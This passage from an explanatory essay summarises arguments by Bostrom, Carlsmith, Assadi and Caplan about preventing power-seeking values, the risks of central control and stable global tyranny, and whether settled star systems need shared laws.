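Targeting only the worst values would need less control than freezing everyone's. But the authority would still have to recognise those values early, including among its own officials, who might come to want power for its own sake. Bostrom doubts that any society could stop agents with such values from ever appearing without banning experiments and personal change, which would make the society undesirable. Some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and Bostrom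 sees no ethical way to remove them. He therefore prefers taxes and subsidies to relying on prevention.

People who favour central control tend to imagine the version they would design, but Carlsmith warns that they might get a much worse one. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global tyranny could be unusually stable, because its elites would see no better way of life in an outside society, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Assadi therefore suggests that coordination among separate powers may be a more promising goal than a world government.

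Defensive advantage also has a risk, as another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out. If nobody can conquer a settled star, nobody can rescue the people who live there from a cruel ruler. Settlers might therefore want shared laws, and a way to enforce them, before the first ships leave.
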